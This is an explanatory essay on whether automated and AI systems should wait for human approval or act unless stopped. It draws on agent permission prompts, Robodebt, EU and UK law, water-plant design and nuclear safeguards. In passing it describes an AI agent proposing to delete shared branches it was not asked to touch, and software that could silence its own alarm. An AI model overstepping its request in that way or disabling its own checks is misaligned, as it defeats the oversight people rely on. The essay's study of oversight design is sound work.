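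The pilot experiments suggest that people are worst at noticing actions they did not ask for, so an approval request should point these out. If a developer asks an agent to delete old local branches and it proposes to delete shared ones too, the approval request should begin with the shared ones. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

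Time pressure made the Boeing 757 pilots miss more conflicts, and the Patriot crew had a minute to decide. When a process can't wait longer for an answer, its designer can ask for the decision earlier. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, since a plan contains more to disagree about. But they show that people will object when they consider the whole job instead of one step.

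Refusing also has to be easy. If a refusal stops the work, annoys a colleague or leaves the reviewer to find an alternative, approving is easier, especially for reviewers who expect blame for delays. In auto mode, a refusal usually requires one more attempt from the agent and nothing from the user. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach, so they don't have to refuse the same idea again in a slightly different form. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because someone who has approved the same kind of request 50 times may just be tired.

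## Who answers for the outcome

When an automated system causes harm, the default affects what investigators will find in its records. Under default-block, a person or program had to release the action, so there should be a record of which one did. Under default-execute, the records may show only that nobody objected. The person who could have objected may have agreed with the action, been looking elsewhere, never received the notice, or had no working way to stop it.

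Suppose a water company's software proposes closing a valve whenever the pressure in a main drops. In one version, the valve closes only if the duty manager approves. In the other, it closes after five minutes unless she objects. Closing the valve on a false alarm is a wrongful execution, and it cuts off a hospital's water. Leaving it open during a real burst is a wrongful block, and it floods nearby basements.

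| Outcome | Record under default-block | Record under default-execute |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes on a false alarm | Request sent at 2:09. The manager approved it at 2:12. | Notice sent at 2:09. No objection by 2:14. |
| The valve stays open during a real burst | Request sent at 2:09. No answer. | Notice sent at 2:09. The manager objected at 2:12. |

Under default-block, a wrongful execution is recorded under the manager's name because she had to approve it. A wrongful block can result from her silence, in which case her name is not attached, or from an outright refusal, in which case it is. Under default-execute, her name is attached to a wrongful block because she had to stop the action, while a wrongful execution results from her silence.

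Other people contributed to all four outcomes. The designer built a screen that shows a single pressure reading. The control-room operator knew the sensor was unreliable. The company, as owner, chose the default and sent the manager 200 messages a night. None of this depends on the default or appears in the log. An investigator who read only the log would blame the manager in two cases and nobody in the other two.

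If the manager expects blame for whatever carries her name, she is safer not answering under either default. Requests then lapse under default-block and bad closures go ahead under default-execute, so each default's typical error becomes more common. This is a prediction from incentives, which a company could test by comparing how often people answer before and after a disciplinary case.

### Does a gate anchor responsibility?

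Liu argues that a gate solves much of this problem. LERA requires a judgment before execution, and its gate is meant to give every high-stakes action what Liu calls an "explicit, non-bypassable human anchor point for accountability", so that responsibility can't get lost in the system's complexity. The World Reliability Ruleset adds a log that records whether the gate permitted or blocked each request and which constraints the request met or violated. Liu expects such a log to be better evidence than risk scores reconstructed after an accident.

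The log would help auditors, who can check a named condition more easily than a weighted score. But it does not determine who should answer for a permitted action. Liu assigns responsibility to whoever "authorized, implemented, or enabled the execution path", which at the water company means the manager, the designer, the operator and the owner. Liu also states that the ruleset does not determine who is accountable. The gate therefore establishes when responsibility begins, but somebody else must decide how to divide it.

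A log entry can also be accurate but misleading. At Warsaw, a log of the spoiler gate would have correctly shown that the left shock absorber was not compressed, but not that the aircraft was already on the runway or who had decided that both shock absorbers had to be compressed.

Liu's claim is weakest on blocked actions. Liu writes that when the gate blocks an action, "no responsibility for real-world harm is incurred". Nobody is responsible for harm the blocked action would have done, but whoever chose the rule that kept the valve open bears responsibility for the flooded basements. A log that records every block as harmless also gives nobody a reason to look for wrongful blocks.

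### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from a reactor. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that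 stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

The backup cooling was default-execute, since the pumps ran unless someone stopped them. The operators wrongly blocked the cooling by interrupting it, which was a visible act by identifiable people. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found problems throughout the plant's management. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. But the commission also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

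Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame exceeded their share of the control, not that they did nothing wrong. Because Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, the cases can't show how often this happens. Official inquiries sometimes look beyond the operators. British regulators fined Citigroup's London business after examining how it had designed its blocks and warnings, and the SEC fined Knight Capital as a firm. At Warsaw, however, the investigators attributed the accident to the crew.

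Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car was a default-execute system because it kept driving unless its safety driver intervened. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A gate can make a crumple zone worse because it records a person's approval of the action. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had approved the shot, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no independent evidence. Liu warns against giving people such "illusory control", in which they carry legal liability without real power, and proposes letting the gate's fixed constraints overrule a human approval. This protects the approver only when those constraints cover the danger. In other cases, blaming someone for an approval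 is fair only if they had evidence to judge by, time to use it and the freedom to refuse.

### Why wrongful blocks attract less blame

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from an act more severely than the same harm from a failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron, in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), asked people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make the opponent ill. In one version, the player recommends the dish. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player's intention and the result were the same.

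Haidt and Baron found in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions* (1996) that omission bias shrank when a person's role made them responsible for the other's welfare. Most people would expect a doctor or a plant operator to act, so the bias may be weaker in the jobs where gates matter most. These experiments also concern individuals in short stories, so applying them to a company that installs a gate is an inference.

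If the tendency does carry over, a wrongful block at the water company will attract less blame when the manager fails to answer than when she objects, even though the basements flood either way. Elish's idea leads to a similar prediction, because a crumple zone needs a person close to the failure, and that person is less obvious when a request goes unanswered. The two ideas differ when someone has a clear duty to answer. Omission bias may then be weak, and the person who failed to respond can become the crumple zone, even if the owner had sent them more requests than anyone could read.

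Often nobody can identify the victims of a wrongful block. Suppose a gate delays a treatment for 1,000 patients, and the delay raises the risk of death from 2 to 3 percent. About 30 patients die instead of 20, but nobody can tell which ten would have lived, and each death looks like the result of the disease. The harm from some wrongful executions, such as releasing a slightly contaminated batch of medicine, is just as hard to trace, but there is at least an action to investigate. The four patients who missed a drug because of the Philadelphia prescribing block were identified during a randomized trial that a review board was monitoring, and outside such a trial a hospital might never have counted them.

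An owner who counts only complaints and named victims will underestimate the harm from blocks and choose default-block too often. An owner may instead underestimate the harm from executing if the people harmed by an action are poor, scattered or unlikely to complain.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made that second mistake on a national scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated income checks to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. The figures below come from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview at length.

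The Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records for years. If the two disagreed, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department might then raise a debt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Raising a debt was default-block because it required evidence that the person had been overpaid.

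Robodebt reversed the default. The system sent the recipient an income figure from the tax office and a request to explain any discrepancy online. If the recipient did not respond or could not explain it, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid. It could also add a 10 percent penalty.

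The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and received benefits. If the employer reported the $26,000 as income for the whole year, the system treated it as $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. People who confirmed that they had earned $26,000 that year could receive a debt based on that answer, with no warning that the system would average it.

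Objecting was hard. The department's website told people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back up to five years. Some employers had closed, and letters went to old addresses. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. People who never made contact could not stop a wrong debt, so c, the share of harmful actions the interrupt stops in the expected-loss rule, could hardly exceed 0.4. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded from the pilot that 60 percent of planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. The government went ahead, and from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had formerly reviewed in a year. By 27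 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The scheme looked efficient partly because it saved the department's officers time, while recipients who objected had to search for old payslips. The expected-loss rule gives the right answer only if it includes losses to people outside the organization.

When the Ombudsman questioned the scheme's legality again in 2018, officials defended it by saying they used averaging only where people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. The penalty similarly relied on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report their income. Officials thus treated a missing reply as evidence against a person, even though it might have meant only that the person had moved house.

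Each successful objection stopped only one debt. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaged income could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging, and few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the practice was not permissible. Nobody finalized the advice or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, while settling a court case.

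A default-execute system keeps acting while its owners argue about whether it should. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews, or four in five, came after the start of 2017. By then, in the Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent.

The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. With later class actions, the cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The measures that included Robodebt had been expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

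Responsibility was harder to assign than the cost. In its 2023 response, a government of the rival party held former ministers ultimately responsible. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One had misled officials preparing the original proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. Neither finding was about the decision to treat silence as proof of a debt. The NACC did not refer the two for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

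### How the law assigns the default

European and British law use both defaults for automated decisions. The table shows what each rule requires or allows when no person steps in.

| Rule | If no person steps in |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14: means of stopping a high-risk system | The system keeps running. |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: remote biometric identification | Nobody may act on the match. |
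| EU GDPR, Article 22: general rule | The organization may not make the decision. |
| EU GDPR, Article 22: exceptions | The decision stands unless the person contests it. |
| UK rule since 2026: most personal data | The decision stands unless the person contests it. |
| UK rule since 2026: sensitive data | The organization may not make the decision, with limited exceptions. |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Such a procedure interrupts a system that is already running, so a default-execute system can comply. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, which helps prevent a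 crumple zone.

The article is default-block for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because two people who rely on the same blurred image may make the same mistake, like rollup watchers who all run the same faulty software. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, which are obvious uses of the technology.

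The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometrics, so designers need to check the current date for their system.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice has read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

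The UK inherited this rule but has since moved from default-block to default-execute for most of the decisions it covers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, permits these decisions as long as the organization tells people about them and lets people respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general prohibition remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

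Robodebt is a warning about relying on such safeguards, because it also offered people a chance to respond. The UK rule is stricter, since an organization that hid its telephone number and did not explain its calculations would struggle to show that it had enabled anyone to get human help. But the person affected still has to receive the notice, understand it and act. An organization that relies on this default should measure how many people do.

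Both laws apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", the phrase used in the UK Act. They may therefore still apply when an employee approves every recommendation without looking at it. In a related 2023 ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), is not law. It would require the company's models to accept shutdown. This is an interrupt, which by itself leaves a model working until someone stops it. The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, which is default-block for anything the rules forbid. In cases the rules do not mention, the model would still go ahead unless somebody noticed. Microsoft was not yet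 using the draft in training when it published it in September 2026.

In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on matters including human oversight and independent checks. A commitment to human control is compatible with either default, because a government could meet it with a stop button (default-execute) or by requiring approval for each action (default-block). Burnham's warning about AI that improves itself without human direction fits default-block better, since a stop button is of little use if people learn of a change only after it has happened. Negotiators would need to name the actions that require prior approval.

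### What to record for each action

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that officials document the assumptions behind compliance measures and the sources of their data. It also recommended that the government make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts, and that departments finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. These recommendations cover the owner's decisions, which an ordinary log of approvals leaves out.

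A designer should require the following records for both defaults, including for actions that did not happen.

| Record | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The proposed action, the default in force and the version of the rule | Whether the system behaved as its owner intended |
| The evidence for each condition, with its source and age | Whether the gate relied on a broken or outdated measurement |
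| The result of each check: passed, refused or could not check | Whether a block came from the rule or from a fault |
| When the notice arrived, who opened it and when the veto window closed | Whether silence could have meant consent |
| Whether the stop was working and the person had authority to use it | Whether an objection could have had any effect |
| Who approved, refused or objected, and what their screen showed | What the person could reasonably have known |
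| How many other requests that person had received during the shift | Whether the owner had left them time to decide |
| Any override or changed limit, with the name and the reason | Whether someone weakened the gate beforehand |
| What happened to the process or person after a block or a lapsed request | Whether the block was wrongful |
| Complaints, appeals and their results, grouped by rule | Whether separate errors have a common cause |
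| Who chose the default, on what estimates, and when they last reviewed it | What the owner should answer for |

These records will seldom show wrongful blocks, so the owner also has to find out what happened after a random sample of blocked and lapsed actions. At the water company, that would mean checking whether a main had really burst each time a request went unanswered.

The records must be kept for as long as somebody may have to answer for the action. The AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, the same period for which Australia's welfare department told people to keep their payslips. An organization that can demand money after five years should keep its own evidence for at least that long, and give a copy to the people it may pursue at the time of the action.

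## Using both defaults in one system and checking that they hold

Most installations need both defaults, because some of their actions can wait for a person and others can't. One example is a hypothetical plant that treats river water for a town. Software runs the plant, with one operator on duty and another on standby. The plant filters the water, adds chlorine to kill germs, and holds it in a tank for about 90 minutes before pumping it out. A water tower in the town stores another 12 hours' supply.

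Real plants also sometimes run with no one present. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* requires such plants to have alarms for a failed chemical feeder, a dose outside the desired range and a loss of power. It also requires manual override of every operation, battery backup for the controls, standby operators and a daily visit. A designer who meets these requirements still has to decide which actions the software may take before anyone steps in.

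### Choosing a default for each action

| Action | If nobody does it | Point of no return | Default | Response to a lost signal | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the chlorine dose | The dose stays the same, which is safe until the river water changes. | Badly treated water leaves the tank. | Execute for small changes, block for large ones | The pump keeps the last dose and an alarm sounds. | The plant engineer for the limits, the duty operator for large changes |
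| Open a relief valve | Pressure rises until a pipe bursts. | The pipe bursts, within seconds. | Execute | A spring opens a second valve at a slightly higher pressure. | The plant engineer |
| Close a main | If the main has burst, it floods the street. | Fire hydrants lose pressure, within a minute. | Block | The valve stays where it is. | The duty operator |
| Silence an alarm | The noise continues. | The fault behind the alarm does its harm. | Block | The alarm sounds. | The operator who silences it |
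| Order supplies | The chlorine runs out in three weeks. | The supplier's truck leaves. | Execute after a 24-hour veto window | The order waits and the purchasing officer gets a message. | The purchasing officer |
| Install an update | The old version keeps running, faults included. | The new version starts controlling equipment. | Block | The old version keeps running. | The plant engineer |

The dose needs two defaults because small corrections are frequent and nearly harmless, while a large one could make the water unsafe. Suppose the usual dose is 2 milligrams per litre and the software may change it by 0.1 without approval. Ten increases of that size would add 1 milligram per litre, half the usual dose, without anyone approving them. The designer therefore also needs to limit the total change in a day. Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard limit of this kind on the total value of a basket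 of orders.

Keeping the last dose after a lost signal is safe only for a while. If the chlorine reading has not returned after an hour, the plant could stop pumping and let the town use the water in the tower. The operators then have up to 12 hours to repair the sensor before keeping the plant stopped also becomes unsafe.

The six defaults also depend on one another. Small dose changes can go ahead without approval partly because an alarm will sound if the chlorine drifts out of range. If the software could silence that alarm, it could remove the interrupt on its own actions. An update can change the rules for all the other actions, so it needs the strictest gate even though it moves no valve or pump.

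### When a request gets no answer

A designer can set the system to respond to an unanswered request by refusing the action, proceeding with it, asking someone else, or falling back to a safer action. Refusing suits the update, because the old software can run for another day. Proceeding suits the supply order, because the purchasing officer can return surplus chlorine, but the town can't go without chlorine. Asking someone else makes sense when the decision needs judgment and there is still time. Falling back makes sense when both the full action and doing nothing could cause serious harm.

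*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a step called "Defer" that puts a deadline on waiting. Suppose an AI agent is about to change a company record, but a security check on the computer it is using has not finished. The policy engine, the program that decides what the agent may do, holds the action. If the check succeeds before the deadline, the action goes ahead. If the deadline passes first, the engine evaluates the action again instead of releasing it automatically, and may choose another response, often "Pause" or "Escalate".

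Policies also need to state how the next response ends. In Tallam's definition, a pause can have a time limit, and the agent resumes when it runs out. A deferred action that moves to such a pause could therefore go ahead without anyone responding, unless a later check stops it. In an escalation, the agent could wait indefinitely, because it needs a response from a person or another authority and the definition includes no deadline. Tallam requires policies to explicitly authorize irreversible actions, such as sending an email. The same policies could forbid those actions from going ahead because a time limit has run out.

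At the water plant, a request for a large dose change could go to the duty operator for 20 minutes and then to the standby operator for another 20. If neither answers, the software stops the pumps to the town, which takes ten minutes. The sequence lasts 50 minutes, less than the 90 minutes that water spends in the tank. But on a hot day, demand may double and the water may pass through in 45 minutes. The same sequence would then end five minutes too late, so the software should calculate the deadlines from the current flow.

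Operators have less time to decide whether to close a main. The software could give each operator three minutes to respond, then limit the flow to the highest rate the main normally carries. If the main has burst, the limit reduces the flooding, and if the alarm is false, most customers will notice nothing. But firefighters drawing water from several hydrants can produce sensor readings like those from a burst main, and the limit would reduce their supply. The fire service therefore needs a way to lift the limit immediately.

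### Keeping the number of requests manageable

These rules work only if the operators usually have time to answer. If each request takes 90 seconds to review, 40 requests an hour take up the whole hour, while eight take 12 minutes.

Requests tend to arrive in bunches, so delays become serious before there are enough requests to fill the hour. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 90 seconds.

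| Requests per hour | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 11 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 32 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 36 requests an hour, the average request to close a main would pass both three-minute deadlines before the duty operator opened it. Urgent requests should therefore go to the front of the queue. If 32 of the 40 requests are for small dose changes and those are allowed to go ahead within the daily limit, only eight need a person.

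Some requests will go unanswered even at a rate of eight an hour, or 64 in an eight-hour shift. If the duty operator misses one in ten, about six go to the standby operator. If the standby operator also misses one in ten of those, the plant will apply its final rule about twice every three shifts. The designer should therefore treat that rule as part of normal operation and test it as thoroughly as the others.

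### When both errors are intolerable

The water plant can tolerate a few wasted deliveries or a short interruption in supply, but nuclear weapons allow no comparable compromise. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders refer to an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president authorizes its use and never detonate otherwise. A weapon that fired unless somebody stopped it would violate "never", and one that waited for a signal would violate "always" if an attack destroyed the link carrying the signal.

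The department sets numerical limits for "never". In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates accidentally before it receives the signals that enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the chance that it detonates before it receives the enabling signals must not exceed one in a million.

To meet these limits, designers put the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Energy can pass through the barrier only by way of two switches called stronglinks, each responding only to its own pattern of pulses. A person must enter the first pattern, and the weapon can't store it. The second comes from sensors that confirm the weapon is following its expected flight path. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Other parts, called weaklinks, are necessary for detonation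 but fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do, so severe damage should leave the weapon unable to detonate.

Requiring both signals has the same drawback as a two-out-of-two vote for a safety trip, since losing either one blocks the action. Designers can compensate by sending each signal over more than one channel. As an example with invented figures, suppose that channels fail independently and that each produces a false signal once in 1,000 cases and loses a real one once in 100.

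| Arrangement | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, one channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two signals, both required, one channel each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two signals, both required, two channels each | 4 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

With two channels for each signal, either channel alone can deliver it. The third arrangement fails to act about a hundredth as often as the second, while false actions rise only from one to four in a million. The water plant could likewise require both a fall in pressure and a rise in flow before asking to close a main, and measure each with two sensors.

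### Permissive action links

Stronglinks and weaklinks protect mainly against accidents, while a permissive action link protects against unauthorized use. It is a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Soldiers without the code can guard, move and maintain the weapon but cannot arm or launch it. Later versions lock after a limited number of wrong attempts.

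President Kennedy ordered these links for US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Sandia, the laboratory that developed the links, explains in *Always/Never*, an account of its documentary, that the Eisenhower administration had shared weapons with NATO allies. Kennedy's administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use these weapons without the president's consent. US military leaders resisted the links for years, partly because a faulty lock could disable a weapon in a crisis.

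A permissive action link is default-block, so a missing code has the same effect as a refusal. The "always" half of the rule therefore depends on getting the order and the code through. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US rules require tests of the whole sequence, from sending the message to releasing the weapon. The military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, and it reports the results every year. Testing only the lock would not show whether the crew had received the message.

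A system can also have a lock that blocks no one. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could not prevent a launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon told Congress the Air Force had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. In a reply posted by Princeton University, Blair cited a 1973 technical manual with instructions for crews to normally leave the code switches at 00000000.

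The manual supports Blair but does not settle the dispute, because the switches might have been kept at zero while the real code was different. If Blair is right, the missiles officially had a gate, but anyone at the controls who knew about the zeros could get past it.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners worried that a surprise attack would kill the leaders who could order retaliation. If every launch needed a fresh order from the top, the leaders' silence would then block it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes how the Soviet command system dealt with this. A central or reserve command centre could order retaliation without the supreme commander only if three conditions held:

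- The system confirmed that it had lost contact with the supreme commander.
- Sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- The supreme commander had already authorized this kind of retaliation, probably early in the crisis.

Lost contact therefore led to action only when separate evidence supported that action, as in the unblocking scheme for power lines.

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, was a backup system for sending the launch order. Its rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes, so that missiles could launch even if every other link had failed. An early plan used a default-execute design with a veto window. Leaders could switch Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would then launch automatically unless the system's command post received an order to stop within a set time.

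*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed that version. Planners feared that nobody would be able to stop the countdown. In the deployed system, a person at a command centre has to order the rockets to launch.

An interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) supports this account. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and it "was never realized". But in 1992 Korobushin had described an automatic system as real.

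On balance, this evidence suggests that a person takes the final step, but much of it is recollection, and Russia has published very little. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that Perimeter's characteristics remain unknown, although the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, argued that the system could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning can switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation will still be possible if the warning is true. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch within minutes. The argument is sound as long as the sensors give no false alarm and the people at the command post do not mistake something else for an attack. RAND treats a false indication of attack by "Dead Hand" as one of three main paths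 to an unintended nuclear war.

### Finding out whether the real default has changed

A default can change without anyone deciding to change it. Wisconsin requires a plant's operations manual to cover "challenge testing" of the communication and control systems, in which staff create a condition to see how the system responds. The invented plant could use these four checks.

| Check | Expected reading | Reading that shows the default has changed |
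|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the chlorine sensor for ten minutes | The dose stays the same and an alarm sounds within a minute. | The software keeps changing the dose, so a check that should block without evidence now lets changes through. |
| Send a test alarm and time everything until the pumps stop | The pumps stop within 45 minutes, the shortest time water spends in the tank. | The stop takes longer, so bad water reaches the town as if no interrupt existed. |
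| Count overrides and unanswered requests each month | Both are rare, and most overrides have a good reason. | Operators override nearly every refusal, so the gate has become default-execute, or the fallback settles many of the requests. |
| Compare the list of temporary bypasses with the equipment | Each bypass has a reason, an owner and an end date that has not passed. | A bypass has outlived its purpose, so the gate exists only in the documents. |

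The first check must interrupt the real signal, because a simulated fault may not travel through the same wires and programs. Staff should run it when the water tower is full, with an operator beside the pump. They should cut one signal at a time, then cut power to the whole control room, which may disable the sensor, the network and the alarm together. If the screen still shows a normal chlorine level after someone unplugs the sensor, the software is probably repeating an old value. The relief valve needs a separate test under pressure on an isolated section of pipe, because cutting its signal at normal pressure doesn't show whether the valve works.

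The timing test has to include the people. An announced test at ten in the morning mostly measures the equipment, while an unannounced one at three in the morning also measures how long it takes to wake the standby operator. Even if 20 tests all finish in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The engineer should also repeat the test after an increase in pumping speed or a change in staffing.

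Counts need interpretation. Suppose the software asks to make 200 large dose changes in a month, and the operators approve 120, refuse 20 and leave 60 unanswered. The written default is to wait for approval, but the fallback applied to three requests in ten. For supply orders, the useful number is how many notices the purchasing officer opened. If 28 of 30 went unread, the veto window delays orders by a day without giving anyone a real chance to object. A sudden fall in overrides may only mean that somebody raised a limit so that the warnings no longer appear.

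Some bypasses will not show up in any of these counts. Suppose a technician fixes the chlorine reading at a normal value while cleaning the sensor and forgets to release it. The software then checks every proposed dose against a reading that never changes, so it sends no warnings and the operators have nothing to override. Someone has to inspect the equipment itself for fixed readings, disconnected alarms and switches left on manual, and the daily visit is a good time to do it.

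Each bypass should end automatically unless somebody renews it, with one exception. If a technician is still working on a pump, restoring automatic control could start it without warning, so the bypass should stay in place and the system should alert the duty operator, who can check whether the work has finished.
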